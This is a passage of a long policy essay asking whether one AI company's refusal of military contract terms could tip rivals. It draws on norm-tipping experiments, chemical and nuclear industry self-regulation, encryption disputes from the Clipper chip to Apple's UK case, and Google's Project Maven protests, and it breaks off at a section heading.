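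Later work has mostly widened the range of estimates for how large a committed minority must be to change a convention. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) still gives 20 to 30 percent as typical, but *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024) cites estimates from 3.5 to 40 percent. In *Group interactions modulate critical mass dynamics in social convention*, Iacopini, Petri and colleagues (2021) modeled people who interact in groups instead of pairs and found that a very small minority can sometimes succeed. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024) studied groups of language models and found that the size of the minority needed depended on which name it was trying to displace. Populations of one Llama model dropped the less favored name without any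 committed minority.

If most companies privately want the contract, a few committed signers may be enough to end a shared limit, but it may take more than a few committed refusers to establish one.

### Norms that are costly to leave

Names are an unusually easy case. Efferson (2021), in *Policy to activate cultural change to amplify policy*, compares them to the side of the road people drive on, which Sweden switched in ten minutes one morning in 1967. In both cases, everyone wants to match everyone else, people's preferences don't change, and nobody much cares which option is chosen, whereas AI companies do care.

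Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020), in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, ran a harder test with 1,020 students in 54 groups, most of them of 20 people. In each period, randomly paired subjects chose blue or green. At first everyone earned more from blue, so blue became the norm. Over time, more and more subjects stood to earn more from green, until all of them did. Subjects whose partner chose the other color paid a penalty, which grew with the number of people in the group who chose that other color. The first to leave blue therefore paid the most, even when nearly everyone would have gained if the group had switched together.

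The model behind the experiment gives each group a tipping threshold, the share of people who must have left blue before leaving pays even for someone who expects to influence nobody. It equals

0.5 − 0.5 × b/p,

where b is the net benefit of choosing one's preferred color and p is the maximum penalty. If the benefit is 14 percent of the penalty, the threshold is 43 percent. If the benefit is 54 percent of the penalty, the threshold is 23 percent. The model predicted that groups would almost always change below a threshold of about 35 percent and rarely above it. Six groups played under each condition.

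| Condition | Tipping threshold | Groups that changed, out of six |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 43% | 0 |
| Larger benefit from green | 30% | 6 |
| Smaller penalty | 23% | 5 |
| Subjects set the penalty themselves | 40% on average | 1 |
| Groups of 10 instead of 20 | 43% | 3 |
| Instant news of others' choices | 43% | 1 |
| Information on what people in other groups preferred | 43% | 4 |
| A poll of the group's own preferences | 43% | 5 |
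| A reward for those who moved first | 43% | 3 |

In the first four conditions, the model correctly predicted 23 of 24 outcomes. When subjects could set the penalty, they set it too high and raised it over time, apparently to avoid the losses of a transition. Subjects who had just lost money to a mismatch were especially likely to raise it. The subjects who moved first tended to tolerate risk and dislike conformity. Most of them would have earned more if everybody had stayed with blue, even in groups that did switch away from it.

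In the conditions that left the threshold at 43 percent, which offer the most useful comparison for companies, telling subjects what others wanted helped far more than quickly telling them what others were doing. Instant news even reduced attempts to leave blue, probably because it showed would-be leaders how alone they were. If a company refuses a contested term and its rivals stay silent or sign the same week, the next company may be discouraged from refusing in much the same way. A credible sign that several rivals dislike the term might do more to encourage that company than the first refusal itself.

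The experiment differs from a dispute with a government because its penalty depends on being in the minority. Once most people choose green, those still choosing blue face a larger penalty. A government buyer that punishes companies for refusing its terms may find this harder when most companies refuse, but it will not start punishing the companies that signed. Pressure on those companies would have to come from somebody else, such as employees or other customers.

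### When an authority can punish

*Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction* (Cason and Mui, 2012) uses a game that is closer to this situation. A leader can take 6 units from one of two other players. Half of that is destroyed, and the leader can give 1 of the remaining 3 units to the other player to buy support. The leader is stopped only if both players challenge, and challenging is costly whether or not it works. A player who cares only about money will never challenge a leader when they benefit from the theft, and the victim, knowing this, has no reason to challenge alone.

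A government that penalizes one company and gives its business to another creates a similar problem, because whether resistance succeeds depends on the company that stands to gain. Only the payoffs are comparable, since a lawful buyer choosing among suppliers is not robbing any of them.

Repeated play reduced divide-and-conquer, but leaders still chose it at least half the time. They also targeted beneficiaries who had challenged them as the next victims. Successful resistance was more common in the early rounds. In a follow-up, the researchers reshuffled the players' labels each period so that the leader could not tell who had challenged. Beneficiaries became significantly more likely to resist. This counts against the reinforcement hypothesis, because a public confrontation removes that anonymity.

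Divide-and-conquer fell substantially when the two players could privately tell each other whether they intended to challenge, and these messages helped more than repetition did. The beneficiary's message was critical, and stated intentions coordinated the players better than their record of past resistance did. If companies behave similarly, a company refusing a contract would benefit more from a rival's advance assurance that it will also decline than from that rival's history of principled statements.

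The difference between companies and individuals may matter less than one would expect. In *Individual versus Group Play in the Repeated Coordinated Resistance Game*, Cason and Mui (2015) had teams make every decision and found the same rates of resistance and divide-and-conquer as when individuals did. However, none of those teams answered to shareholders or stood to lose a large part of its revenue.

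### What 25 percent means among five to ten companies

The 25 percent tipping point is useless as a forecast for AI companies because there are so few of them that the result depends on how they are counted. A quarter of five companies is 1.25, so reaching the threshold takes two companies, or 40 percent of the industry. Two are also enough in an industry of six to eight companies, while an industry of nine or ten needs three. By this count, a single company that refuses would not reach the tipping point in an industry of any of these sizes. But if each rival in an industry of five considers only the other four companies, one refuser makes up 25 percent of them. In a group of 1,000, the difference between the two counts would hardly matter.

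Small groups are also less predictable. Centola and colleagues simulated populations of 20 or more, and the model in the blue-green experiment gives stable predictions only for groups of about ten or more. In that experiment, halving the groups to ten made change more likely, but transitions were slow and full of mismatches, and average earnings were the lowest of any condition. *Collective patterns of social diffusion are shaped by individual inertia and trend-seeking* reports an experiment with even smaller groups, in which 148 people were split into 20 groups of about seven. Players could see what share of the others had chosen each option in the previous round. Models described their decisions unrealistically if they ignored people's tendency to stick with their previous choice and their attraction to options that were gaining popularity. Two refusals may therefore influence a company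 more if the number has risen from one last month than if it has fallen from three.

AI companies also have little time to reach a tipping point. In the naming game, a sharp tipping point emerges only over many rounds. After 20 rounds in a simulated population of 1,000, even a committed minority of 50 percent had not converted everyone else. The experimental groups played about 45 rounds on average, and AI companies will not face that many contested contracts before their products and rivals change.

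Counting labs also assumes that they all have equal influence. Anthropic was 20 percent of five leading labs, but it was the only one with models already in the military's classified systems. The confederates in the naming game also differed from any real company because they lost nothing by holding out and could not go out of business.

There may be no tipping point if companies define themselves against each other. Efferson gives the example of face masks in a pandemic, which some people rejected partly because another group wore them. Similarly, a lab that sells itself as the dependable military supplier might see more value in signing after a competitor refuses. Further refusals would then deepen the division between labs.

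In both the naming game and Granovetter's riot, a single participant can change the outcome. This does apply to a group of five AI companies, where a merger or a new chief executive could have the same effect.

### A code without penalties

Companies can adopt a standard on paper and change very little, whereas experimental subjects cannot pretend to have chosen green. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) lists three hazards for industry codes. Poor performers may join for cover, members may promise more than they do, and some companies may leave others to pay for a reputation that all of them share.

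The best-studied case is Responsible Care, which the US Chemical Manufacturers Association launched in 1989. Accidents had badly damaged the industry's reputation, above all the one at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of the public with a favorable view of the industry fell from 30 to 14 percent, and polls found that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another. Every member had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices, but the codes required no specific reduction in emissions. Members graded their own progress, and the association had expelled nobody for falling short.

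King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care program with other chemical companies, using data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms. US law required the facilities to report their toxic emissions. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity and calculated how far each facility's emissions exceeded the level expected for its size and sector. Companies with higher emissions by this measure were more likely to join the program.

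Membership did not make firms improve faster. On a standardized scale, member firms improved by 0.045 less per year than non-members. This gap is small, about a ninth of the standard deviation in annual improvement, and it was no longer statistically significant after controlling for fixed differences between firms. The result is therefore stronger evidence that the code failed to help than that it did harm.

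In absolute terms, non-members' annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points after the program began, while members' rose by less than 2. King and Lenox suggest this may be because the program drew outside attention to the companies that had not joined. They also say that members may have reported their early emissions more fully, which would make their later progress look slower. Their models explain only a small part of the variation in improvement.

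The same pattern could appear among AI companies. A joint pledge makes it hard to tell committed signatories from those that joined to deflect criticism. A public confrontation exposes differences between companies, because outsiders can ask each rival whether it accepted the government's terms. If outside attention influenced the chemical companies outside the program, one company's refusal could put more pressure on its rivals than a joint pledge would.

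### Audits and sanctions

The chemical industry replied that it was fixing Responsible Care. According to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the industry had replaced the old codes and added a mandatory security program with third-party verification. From 2005, Responsible Care required all members to get third-party certification.

Third-party certification had little measurable effect. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third‐Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no statistically significant average effect on emissions, compared with plants outside the program. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, also found no statistically significant average effect on the probability or severity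 of accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same years. Both results are evidence against the idea that an auditor alone can make a weak code effective, though neither proves that certification did nothing.

*The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King's summary of the research from the Tuck School of Business, pairs impartial checks with outside coercion, either by nongovernmental organizations or through the threat of regulation. An audit can show that a company has broken its word, but someone still has to penalize it. Competitors are badly placed to do so, partly because antitrust rules often limit the penalties an industry can impose on its members.

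The US nuclear power industry had a stronger arrangement. Its Institute of Nuclear Power Operations assessed member companies and could turn to the federal regulator when one of them would not improve. By 2000 it had twice disclosed its findings to the regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. Joseph Rees, who studied the institute, judged it highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. King and Lenox note that the nuclear industry also had fewer companies to manage than the chemical industry, and that regulation had weakened competition among nuclear companies.

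AI has few enough leading companies to fit the nuclear example, but they compete fiercely. A government could still act as the regulator for development commitments and penalize a lab that breaks them. In a dispute like Anthropic's, however, the government penalizes the lab for keeping a usage limit. Courts, legislators, customers or employees would have to enforce such a limit against the government's wishes, and they would need to know what each company had agreed to. The chemical studies were possible because plants had to publish their emissions every year, whereas the terms of a classified contract may never become public.

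## Encryption disputes from the Clipper chip to Apple's cloud backups

Governments were pressing technology companies to drop limits long before any company sold AI to a military. Those disputes were usually about encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. If only the users of a phone or messaging service hold the keys, the company can't read their data, and the police can't get it from the company even with a warrant. Officials have therefore asked companies to keep a way in, which critics call a backdoor. Rivals often sided with the company that resisted. Whether AI companies can be expected to do the same depends on why those rivals did.

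### The Clipper chip

In 1992 AT&T was preparing to sell a device that encrypted ordinary telephone calls. US officials feared that such devices would make wiretaps useless, and in April 1993 the White House proposed an alternative, the Clipper chip, which the National Security Agency (NSA) had designed. The chip would give callers strong encryption while letting agents with legal authority listen in. AT&T agreed immediately to put it in the new device, and the Justice Department bought several thousand of the devices. Other manufacturers were free to decline, but the government hoped that its own purchases and export controls on competing products would make Clipper the standard.

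Every chip had its own permanent key, which the government split in two, storing each half at a different agency. At the start of a call, the phone sent a 128-bit block containing the key for that call, encrypted with the chip's permanent key, along with the chip's serial number and a 16-bit checksum. Agents with a warrant could read the serial number, collect the two halves of the permanent key, decrypt the call's key and listen. The receiving chip would not decrypt the call unless the checksum was correct, which was meant to stop people from sending a false block.

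Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994) that this safeguard was weak. A 16-bit checksum has only 65,536 possible values, so a user could try random blocks until the chip accepted one, which took about 42 minutes on average with Blaze's equipment. The user then had the government's strong encryption, but the government couldn't use the block to decrypt the messages. Few people would wait 42 minutes to make a phone call, but the delay mattered much less for e-mail or stored files. The finding also damaged confidence in the design, which outsiders had been asked to trust even though its algorithm was secret.

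As a public confrontation, Clipper differs somewhat from Anthropic's dispute because no single company led the opposition. It is a better test of whether early accommodation spreads, which it did not in this case. Computer companies, cryptographers and civil liberties groups campaigned against the chip, and in a 1994 Time/CNN poll 80 percent of Americans opposed it once they heard what it did. In July 1994 Vice President Al Gore wrote to Representative Maria Cantwell that the administration would explore alternatives for computer networks. By 1996 Clipper was irrelevant, and the Justice Department remained the only significant buyer of phones that contained it.

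AT&T's rivals had little reason to adopt the Clipper chip. A foreign bank was unlikely to choose a phone that American agents could tap over one they couldn't, and the government's own orders were too small to make up for lost customers. The government had more success when it could offer access to foreign markets. US law treated strong encryption as a munition, and companies could generally export only products with weak keys of about 40 bits. In 1996 IBM's Lotus subsidiary began exporting a version of its Notes software with 64-bit keys, after agreeing to give the NSA 24 bits of each key, which left the agency only 40 bits to search for instead of 64.

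An executive order in November 1996 moved most commercial encryption off the munitions list. For two years, the new policy also let companies export 56-bit products if they promised to develop ways for the authorities to recover keys. By then, several large companies, including IBM and Apple, had joined an alliance to work on key recovery. Many companies that had objected to Clipper bargained over key recovery when exports depended on it, so the industry's resistance to Clipper had not produced a firm norm against government access.

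In January 2000, the US government loosened its export controls to let companies export retail encryption of any strength after a technical review. Resistance by companies was one of several causes. Foreign firms were already selling strong encryption, online commerce needed it, and researchers were challenging the export rules in court. The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 had already required telephone carriers to make their networks accessible to wiretaps, but it exempted them from decrypting messages that customers had encrypted themselves. Apple relied on that law in 2016.

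### Yahoo's secret refusal

The Protect America Act of 2007 let the US government collect the communications of people it reasonably believed to be abroad, without a separate warrant for each target. When officials ordered Yahoo to help, it refused, arguing that the orders violated its customers' Fourth Amendment right against unreasonable searches. The government asked the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which hears such cases in secret, to force Yahoo to comply. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the court ruled against Yahoo on April 25, 2008, and an appeals court upheld the decision on August 22.

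Yahoo began to comply before the second ruling, after the government threatened it with a fine of $250,000 a day during the appeal (Timberg, 2014, *U.S. threatened massive fine to force Yahoo to release data*, Washington Post). The fine would have doubled every week. A Post article carried by the NZ Herald calculated that it would have reached $7.9 sextillion after a year, far more than all the money in the world. Securities law would have required Yahoo to tell its shareholders about a large fine, but the case was classified, and the government wanted its request for the fine to stay secret until 2033.

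Rivals gave Yahoo no public support because they could not know about its case. The ABA Journal's *US threatened $250K daily fine*, summarizing the Post's reporting, however, describes officials showing documents from the case to other technology companies, with the court's permission, to persuade them to hand over data. A leaked NSA slide dates Google's participation in PRISM, the resulting program, to January 2009 and Facebook's to June 2009, both within a year of the appeal ruling. Apple's participation dates from October 2012, and Microsoft had joined before the ruling.

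The government made an example of Yahoo to deter other companies, and it chose who would learn about the case. The other companies learned that Yahoo had lost, but customers, employees and the press did not learn that it had fought the orders. Fear may not have been the only reason this worked, since a company's lawyers could read the ruling and conclude in good faith that the orders were legal.

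A refusal that stays secret can't strengthen a norm, because nobody can praise the company for refusing or blame its rivals for complying. It can still weaken a norm if the government tells the right people about the company's defeat.

Secrecy also misled the public about who had resisted. In January 2009 the appeals court published its opinion with the company's name removed. When Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, revealed PRISM in June 2013, Yahoo appeared as a participant and was heavily criticized, and the law barred it from responding. A week later, The New York Times identified Yahoo as the challenger. About 1,500 pages of documents became public in September 2014, more than six years after Yahoo lost.

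The Yahoo case was unusual because it reached a court. Lawyers who handled national security requests told the New York Times in 2013, in an article preserved by News Sniffer, that technology companies rarely litigated but often pushed back in private negotiations, even if they had to comply in the end. Most resistance of this kind, like most accommodation, leaves no public trace. Disputes become famous when the law lets the company speak and the company expects to gain by speaking. Rivals can also offer support most safely in these disputes, so a list of well-known cases will overstate how often they do so.

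The lasting effect of Yahoo's challenge is harder to judge. The Justice Department points out that the law's successor, the FISA Amendments Act of 2008, gave Americans more protection. For example, it required a judge to approve surveillance of an American abroad, which the attorney general had previously approved alone. But Congress passed the act in July 2008, six weeks before Yahoo lost its appeal, and most legislators did not know that Yahoo was involved, so little of the change can be credited to the company's refusal.

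### Default encryption on phones

The PRISM disclosures gave American companies a commercial reason to resist openly. Timberg describes how suspicion that they had willingly helped the NSA damaged their reputations abroad, including in lucrative European markets. In September 2014 Apple released iOS 8, which encrypted most of the data on an iPhone with a key that depended on the owner's passcode. Apple had previously extracted data from locked phones under court order. It now told customers it could not do so on phones running iOS 8, and advertised this as an advantage over its competitors.

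Google responded within a day by announcing that its next version of Android would encrypt new phones by default. The commitment spread quickly from one company to another, but putting it into practice took longer. Many phone makers used Google's software, and encryption slowed some of their cheaper models. By March 2015 Google had relaxed the requirement, and it did not make default encryption mandatory for most new phones until Android 6.0 that October.

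James Comey, the FBI's director, objected that companies were marketing products that would put people beyond the reach of the law. He warned that investigators were "going dark", meaning they had the legal authority to read messages but no longer had the technical ability. Both companies had changed their products so that they would have nothing to hand over when the next order came, but neither was refusing a particular order at this stage. Each had a competitor advertising the same feature.

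### Apple against the FBI

In December 2015 a married couple killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI recovered one attacker's work iPhone but did not have the passcode. The phone imposed growing delays between wrong guesses and might erase its data after ten. On February 16, 2016 a magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software that would remove these obstacles so the FBI could try every possible passcode by computer.

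The judge relied on the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets federal courts issue orders needed to carry out their other decisions. The government's main precedent was a 1977 case in which the Supreme Court used the act to make a telephone company help with surveillance. The Court considered whether the company was closely enough connected to the matter, whether the burden on it was reasonable, and whether the government needed its help.

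Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, refused in an open letter the same day. Apple argued that the government wanted it to create new software that it considered too dangerous to create. It said that once the software existed, prosecutors across the country would ask for it, and criminals or foreign governments might obtain it. Cook compared it to a master key. Citing the 1994 wiretapping law, the company's lawyers added that Congress had considered such duties and chosen not to impose them. They also argued that forcing engineers to write code against their employer's beliefs violated the right to free speech. They estimated that the work would take six to ten employees two to four weeks.

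The FBI described the request much more narrowly. It wanted help with one phone, and it had a warrant and permission from the phone's owner, the attacker's employer. Apple could keep the software on its own premises and destroy it afterwards. Comey said the FBI owed the victims a thorough investigation, and that the American people, rather than a company or the FBI, should decide how to balance privacy against safety. Prosecutors accused Apple of putting its marketing above a lawful order. But when Congress questioned Comey in March, he conceded that a ruling could serve as a precedent for other phones.

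Apple's competitors backed Apple within weeks. On March 3, Google, Microsoft, Facebook and Amazon signed a joint brief with eleven other companies, and another group of 17, including Twitter, eBay and LinkedIn, filed a second. Intel and AT&T each filed a separate brief. AT&T, which had accepted the Clipper chip on the day the White House announced it, now argued that Congress, not the courts, should decide what help a company owes investigators.

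These companies were defending themselves as well as Apple, because a judge who could make Apple write software to weaken its own product could make Google or Microsoft do the same. They did so even though a Pew Research Center survey in February found that 51 percent of Americans thought Apple should unlock the phone and 38 percent thought it should not. For companies with customers worldwide, the precedent may have mattered more than the views of the American majority.

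The courts never settled the question. A judge in Brooklyn rejected a similar request in a drug case on February 29. The day before the San Bernardino hearing, the government asked for a delay because an outside party had offered a way into the phone, and a week later it withdrew the case. In 2018 the Justice Department's inspector general reported that the FBI unit responsible had waited too long to ask for help from a sister unit whose contractor was already close to a solution. In April 2016 two senators proposed a bill that would have required companies to make data readable under a court order, but it never came to a vote.

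On April 5, eight days after the government withdrew, WhatsApp announced that it had finished encrypting every message and call between its more than one billion users. WhatsApp belonged to Facebook and had signed the joint brief, but Apple's stand cannot have been the reason for the encryption project. WhatsApp had started the work in 2014, well before the San Bernardino attack, and had nearly finished it by the time Apple took its stand. Apple's example may have made WhatsApp more comfortable announcing the result during a national argument.

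### The backups that Apple left readable

Apple had given the FBI a great deal of data from the San Bernardino case before it refused to write the new software. This included the phone's backups on iCloud, Apple's online storage service, the last from October 2015. Apple held the keys to iCloud backups, so it could often read a copy of the data on a customer's encrypted phone.

In January 2020 Reuters reported that Apple had dropped a plan to close this gap. According to current and former FBI officials and Apple employees, Apple told the FBI more than two years earlier that it intended to offer end-to-end encryption for backups, which would have left only users with the keys. The FBI objected, and by the following year Apple had abandoned the plan. Reuters could not determine exactly why. One former employee said the company did not want to provoke the authorities again, while another thought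 it might have worried about customers locking themselves out of their data.

If the objection was the reason, Apple made a private concession on a closely related limit within about two years of the most famous public refusal in the industry. Outsiders who judged the company only by its conduct in 2016 would have missed this. Apple never removed the encryption on its phones, so its public stand did have lasting substance. The limit it dropped was one it had not announced, so no customer could complain about losing it and no rival could be asked to match it.

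Google went further than Apple in the same period. In 2018 it announced that it had encrypted Android backups so that even Google could not read them. In a letter to the director of national intelligence, US senator Wyden (2025) noted that Google turned this protection on by default for billions of users. WhatsApp added optional encrypted backups in 2021. Apple launched its own version, Advanced Data Protection, in December 2022, and the FBI criticized it. Customers have to turn Apple's feature on, so Wyden expected that only a very small share of them benefited.

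The norm, if there was one, kept spreading after one of its leading supporters had apparently paused. Google's move gave Apple less reason to fear acting alone and more reason to worry about falling behind on privacy, one of its selling points. The evidence does not show which of these pressures, if either, changed Apple's mind.

### The British order of 2025

In January 2025 the British government gave Apple a technical capability notice under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. Such a notice requires a company to maintain the ability to help with investigations and forbids it to reveal that it has received one. This notice concerned Advanced Data Protection and reportedly covered users worldwide. The Washington Post revealed the notice on February 7. Two weeks later Apple stopped offering the feature in the United Kingdom and repeated that it had never built a backdoor or master key and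 never would.

That response partly accommodated the government. Apple did not build a way into the protected data of users elsewhere, but new customers in Britain could now use only the standard protection, under which Apple holds the keys to backups and can produce them in response to a warrant. British users lost the stronger protection, which gave the government much of the access it wanted from them. Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, concludes that Apple appears to have effectively complied by withdrawing the feature.

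The British government argues that it is asking for nothing new. In November 2026 a spokesperson quoted by Martin said that judges can already authorize a search of a criminal's home, parcel or car, and that "the online world is no different". By the government's account, Apple had been helping the police for years, and the notice only required it to remain able to do so. The spokesperson added that decisions about public safety must be made by elected governments and independent judges, "not in the boardrooms of technology companies". President Trump had made a similar argument against Anthropic earlier that year, although his administration sided with Apple against the original British demand.

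Four days after Apple withdrew the feature, Meredith Whittaker, president of the nonprofit messaging service Signal, said that Signal would not weaken its privacy guarantees and was ready to leave the British market instead, according to TechRadar's *We will not walk back*. In June 2025 WhatsApp told the BBC that it supported Apple and had applied to give evidence in Apple's legal challenge. Its head, Will Cathcart, warned that the case could encourage other countries to try to break encryption. In July, Computer Weekly's *WhatsApp is refused right to intervene in Apple legal action* reported that the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, the court that hears such complaints, had refused to let WhatsApp intervene.

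Both companies had already threatened in 2023 to leave Britain if a different law forced them to weaken encryption, and WhatsApp told the BBC that it had received no notice of its own. Apple's refusal gave them an occasion to repeat in public a commitment they had already made. Such repetition can strengthen a norm by making it harder to abandon later.

The ban on disclosure made it difficult to tell what rivals were doing. When Wyden's office asked Google whether it had received a British order, the company replied only that it would not be allowed to say. Meta denied in March 2025 that it had received one. Google also issued a denial after Wyden published his letter that July, according to TechSpot's *Google says it never received a UK demand for encryption backdoor*. If companies that have received no order say so, people will suspect that silent companies have received one, but a company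 that had could not safely confirm it.

The most effective pressure on the British government came from Washington. Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, called a demand for access to Americans' data a "clear and egregious violation" of their privacy. Britain dropped the first notice after months of talks with the Trump administration, then issued a second that applied only to British users. Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor* reported that the tribunal dismissed Apple's original case in October 2025 because of a "change in circumstances". The change protected customers who had a powerful government defending them, but it did little for British users, who still could not turn the feature on.

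Apple filed a new complaint in July 2026, according to *Apple challenges the UK's second attempt to gain access to iCloud data* (Hajdari, 2026). On November 19 the tribunal confirmed for the first time that the government had given Apple a notice. The judges rejected officials' argument that merely confirming this would endanger national security, in part because British newspapers had already published details that seemed to come from official briefings. The terms of the notice remain secret, and the tribunal has not ruled on whether it is lawful. A hearing on that question is due in the first half of 2027.

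British customers who turned on the feature before February 2025 still have it, although Apple says they will eventually have to switch it off to keep using iCloud. *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026) cites a MacRumors report that Apple had still set no deadline on November 19. In June 2026 Signal again threatened to leave the country, this time over a plan to screen the content of phones. Nearly two years after the first notice, Apple's rivals have kept their commitments, and Apple has kept its own everywhere except the UK.

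### Why rivals often took the same side

When a company refuses to sell something to a government, a competitor can usually sell it instead. Google could not do this when Apple refused in 2016, because only Apple could produce software that an iPhone would accept as genuine. WhatsApp also could not have complied with the British notice in Apple's place, because it had no access to Apple's backups. Rivals could therefore support Apple without giving up a contract, and if they stayed silent, they might face the next order themselves.

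In the invented example of five firms and one contract, with a total punishment of 5.5, firms B, C and D refused only after others had. If the contract were worth nothing to them, all three would refuse alone, because each values the limit at more than 5.5. The first firm's refusal would then change nobody's decision.

Encryption also helped to sell products. Apple advertised it, Google matched it within a day, and it was the reason people used Signal. A company that gave way to the government risked losing customers to competitors. This commercial motive was weaker when encryption slowed down phone makers' cheaper models, or when the government controlled something companies wanted more, such as permission to export in the 1990s.

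The government was seldom an important customer for the products in dispute. Police forces and ministries buy iPhones, but Apple's revenue comes overwhelmingly from private buyers, so losing an agency's orders would not have threatened the company. Clipper was the exception, because the government tried to create a market through its own purchases. AT&T signed up at once, but its rivals stayed away because private demand was larger. By contrast, a military customer can pay an AI company much more, offer it classified work that few others can, and take the same money to a competitor.

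| Dispute | Could a rival supply what the government wanted? | Could the public see the refusal? | Could the company already do what the government asked? | Rivals within a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipper chip | Yes, any phone maker could use the chip | Yes, though no single company led it | Yes, by installing the chip | Most declined to use it |
| Yahoo's surveillance orders | No, only Yahoo held its users' e-mail | No | Yes, it could read the e-mail | Google and Facebook joined the program |
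| Apple and the FBI | No, only Apple could approve the software | Yes | No, it had to write new software | More than 30 companies backed Apple in court |
| The first British notice | No, only Apple ran iCloud | Yes, after a leak | No, for data with the strongest protection | WhatsApp and Signal backed encryption publicly |

No rival could have taken Yahoo's place as a supplier, yet its rivals complied, so the lack of a replacement supplier is not enough on its own to explain how rivals respond. Unlike Apple's supporters in 2016, Yahoo's rivals could not see the refusal and already had readable data to hand over. They also had a court ruling against them, whereas Apple's supporters were trying to prevent one. Four disputes are too few to separate these causes, and the disputes are not independent, since several of the companies that backed Apple in 2016 had spent the previous three years explaining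 their part in PRISM.

### Limits in a product and limits in a contract

If only customers hold the keys to their messages, a company has to redesign its product before it can read them, whereas it can break a promise not to read them at any time. The company can therefore tell an official that it is unable to help, and no threat or payment will quickly change that. Rivals also get better information, because security researchers can test whether an app really encrypts its messages, much as Blaze tested Clipper, whereas nobody outside the deal can check a clause in a confidential contract.

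Governments can still press a company to remove a limit that is built into its product. In 2016 the FBI demanded software that would remove the iPhone's limits on wrong passcode guesses. Apple had no way to undo the phone's encryption without the passcode, but the rules about wrong guesses were ordinary software that it could replace. In Britain, Apple withdrew an encryption feature from new customers in a single day by changing which accounts could use it. A limit in a product therefore lasts only as long as the company is willing to keep shipping it. Customers can at least see when a limit is withdrawn, and in Britain they noticed within hours.

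Such limits are also blunt, which is governments' most serious objection. Encryption blocks a detective with a valid warrant as completely as it blocks a thief. A contract can be more exact. It can allow a military customer to analyze foreign communications, forbid the mass surveillance of citizens, and make an exception for emergencies.

The limits Anthropic defended in 2026 were of the more exact kind and would be hard to turn into code. A developer can train a model to refuse certain requests, but a request to summarize a set of location records looks the same whether the people in them are foreign soldiers or American protesters, and only the customer knows which they are. A developer could also supply a version without the training, just as Apple could have written the software the FBI wanted. Unless someone finds a technical way to tell permitted uses from forbidden ones, usage limits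 on military AI will depend mostly on the contract and on whether the supplier is willing to lose the customer over them.

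## Employee protests over defense contracts since 2018

A supplier's willingness to lose a military customer depends partly on its employees, who may object to work that managers want. Google gave up a Pentagon contract in 2018 after thousands of its employees protested. The company was responding to its employees rather than refusing a government demand, so this was not quite a public confrontation. But competitors could see a leading AI developer give up military work, and they had years to decide whether to do the same.

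### Google and Project Maven

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 because its drones recorded more video than its analysts could watch. It wanted software to find people, vehicles and other objects in the footage. The Intercept (2018) reported that Google won a contract that September and tried to conceal it by working through ECS Federal, a contractor in Virginia. Executives played down the deal as worth only $9 million, although the company expected the work to grow to $250 million a year.

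Google maintained that its software only recognized images and did no harm in itself, but the Pentagon had asked bidders for technology to help it target bombing strikes against the Islamic State.

Journalists revealed Google's Project Maven contract in March 2018, and by June more than 4,000 employees had signed a letter of protest. They wanted Google to cancel the contract and adopt an enforceable policy against ever building warfare technology, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software* (2018). In a passage quoted by Common Dreams (2018), they also argued that Microsoft's and Amazon's participation "doesn't make this any less risky for Google", because its history, its motto "Don't Be Evil" and its reach into billions of lives set it apart. They were in effect asking Google to keep a higher standard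 than its rivals, so a successful protest would produce a safety commitment at one company, and its rivals would have no particular reason to feel bound by it.

About a dozen employees resigned, in what Gizmodo (2018) described as the first known mass resignations at Google over a business decision. More than 700 academics signed a separate letter against the contract. On June 1, Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would let the contract lapse in March 2019 and would not seek another, according to Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). Boing Boing's *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract* (2018) quotes Gizmodo's report that she said the backlash had been terrible for the company. Because her reason concerned Google's reputation, it left open whether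 the company would return to such work once the publicity faded.

Google published its AI Principles within days. It promised not to design or deploy AI for weapons, for other technologies meant mainly to injure people, or for surveillance that violates "internationally accepted norms". It said it would keep working with the military in other areas, including cybersecurity, training, recruitment, and search and rescue. The employees had asked for much more. The principles still allowed Google to be a large military supplier and to decide for itself which surveillance norms counted as internationally accepted.

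In October 2018 Google withdrew from the competition for JEDI, a $10 billion contract to build the Pentagon's cloud computing system. The company said that it could not be sure the work would fit its AI Principles and that it lacked some of the government certifications the contract required, so the withdrawal was not purely the second ethical refusal that reports often describe. Google also said it would have bid for parts of JEDI if the Pentagon had divided the work among several suppliers, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Google bows out of Pentagon’s $10 billion cloud-computing race*. The week before the withdrawal, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had met defense officials to ease tensions over Maven. Edwards (2018) quotes a Google executive as saying that the company was "heavily pursuing" Pentagon contracts open to more than one cloud supplier.

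### Who took over the work

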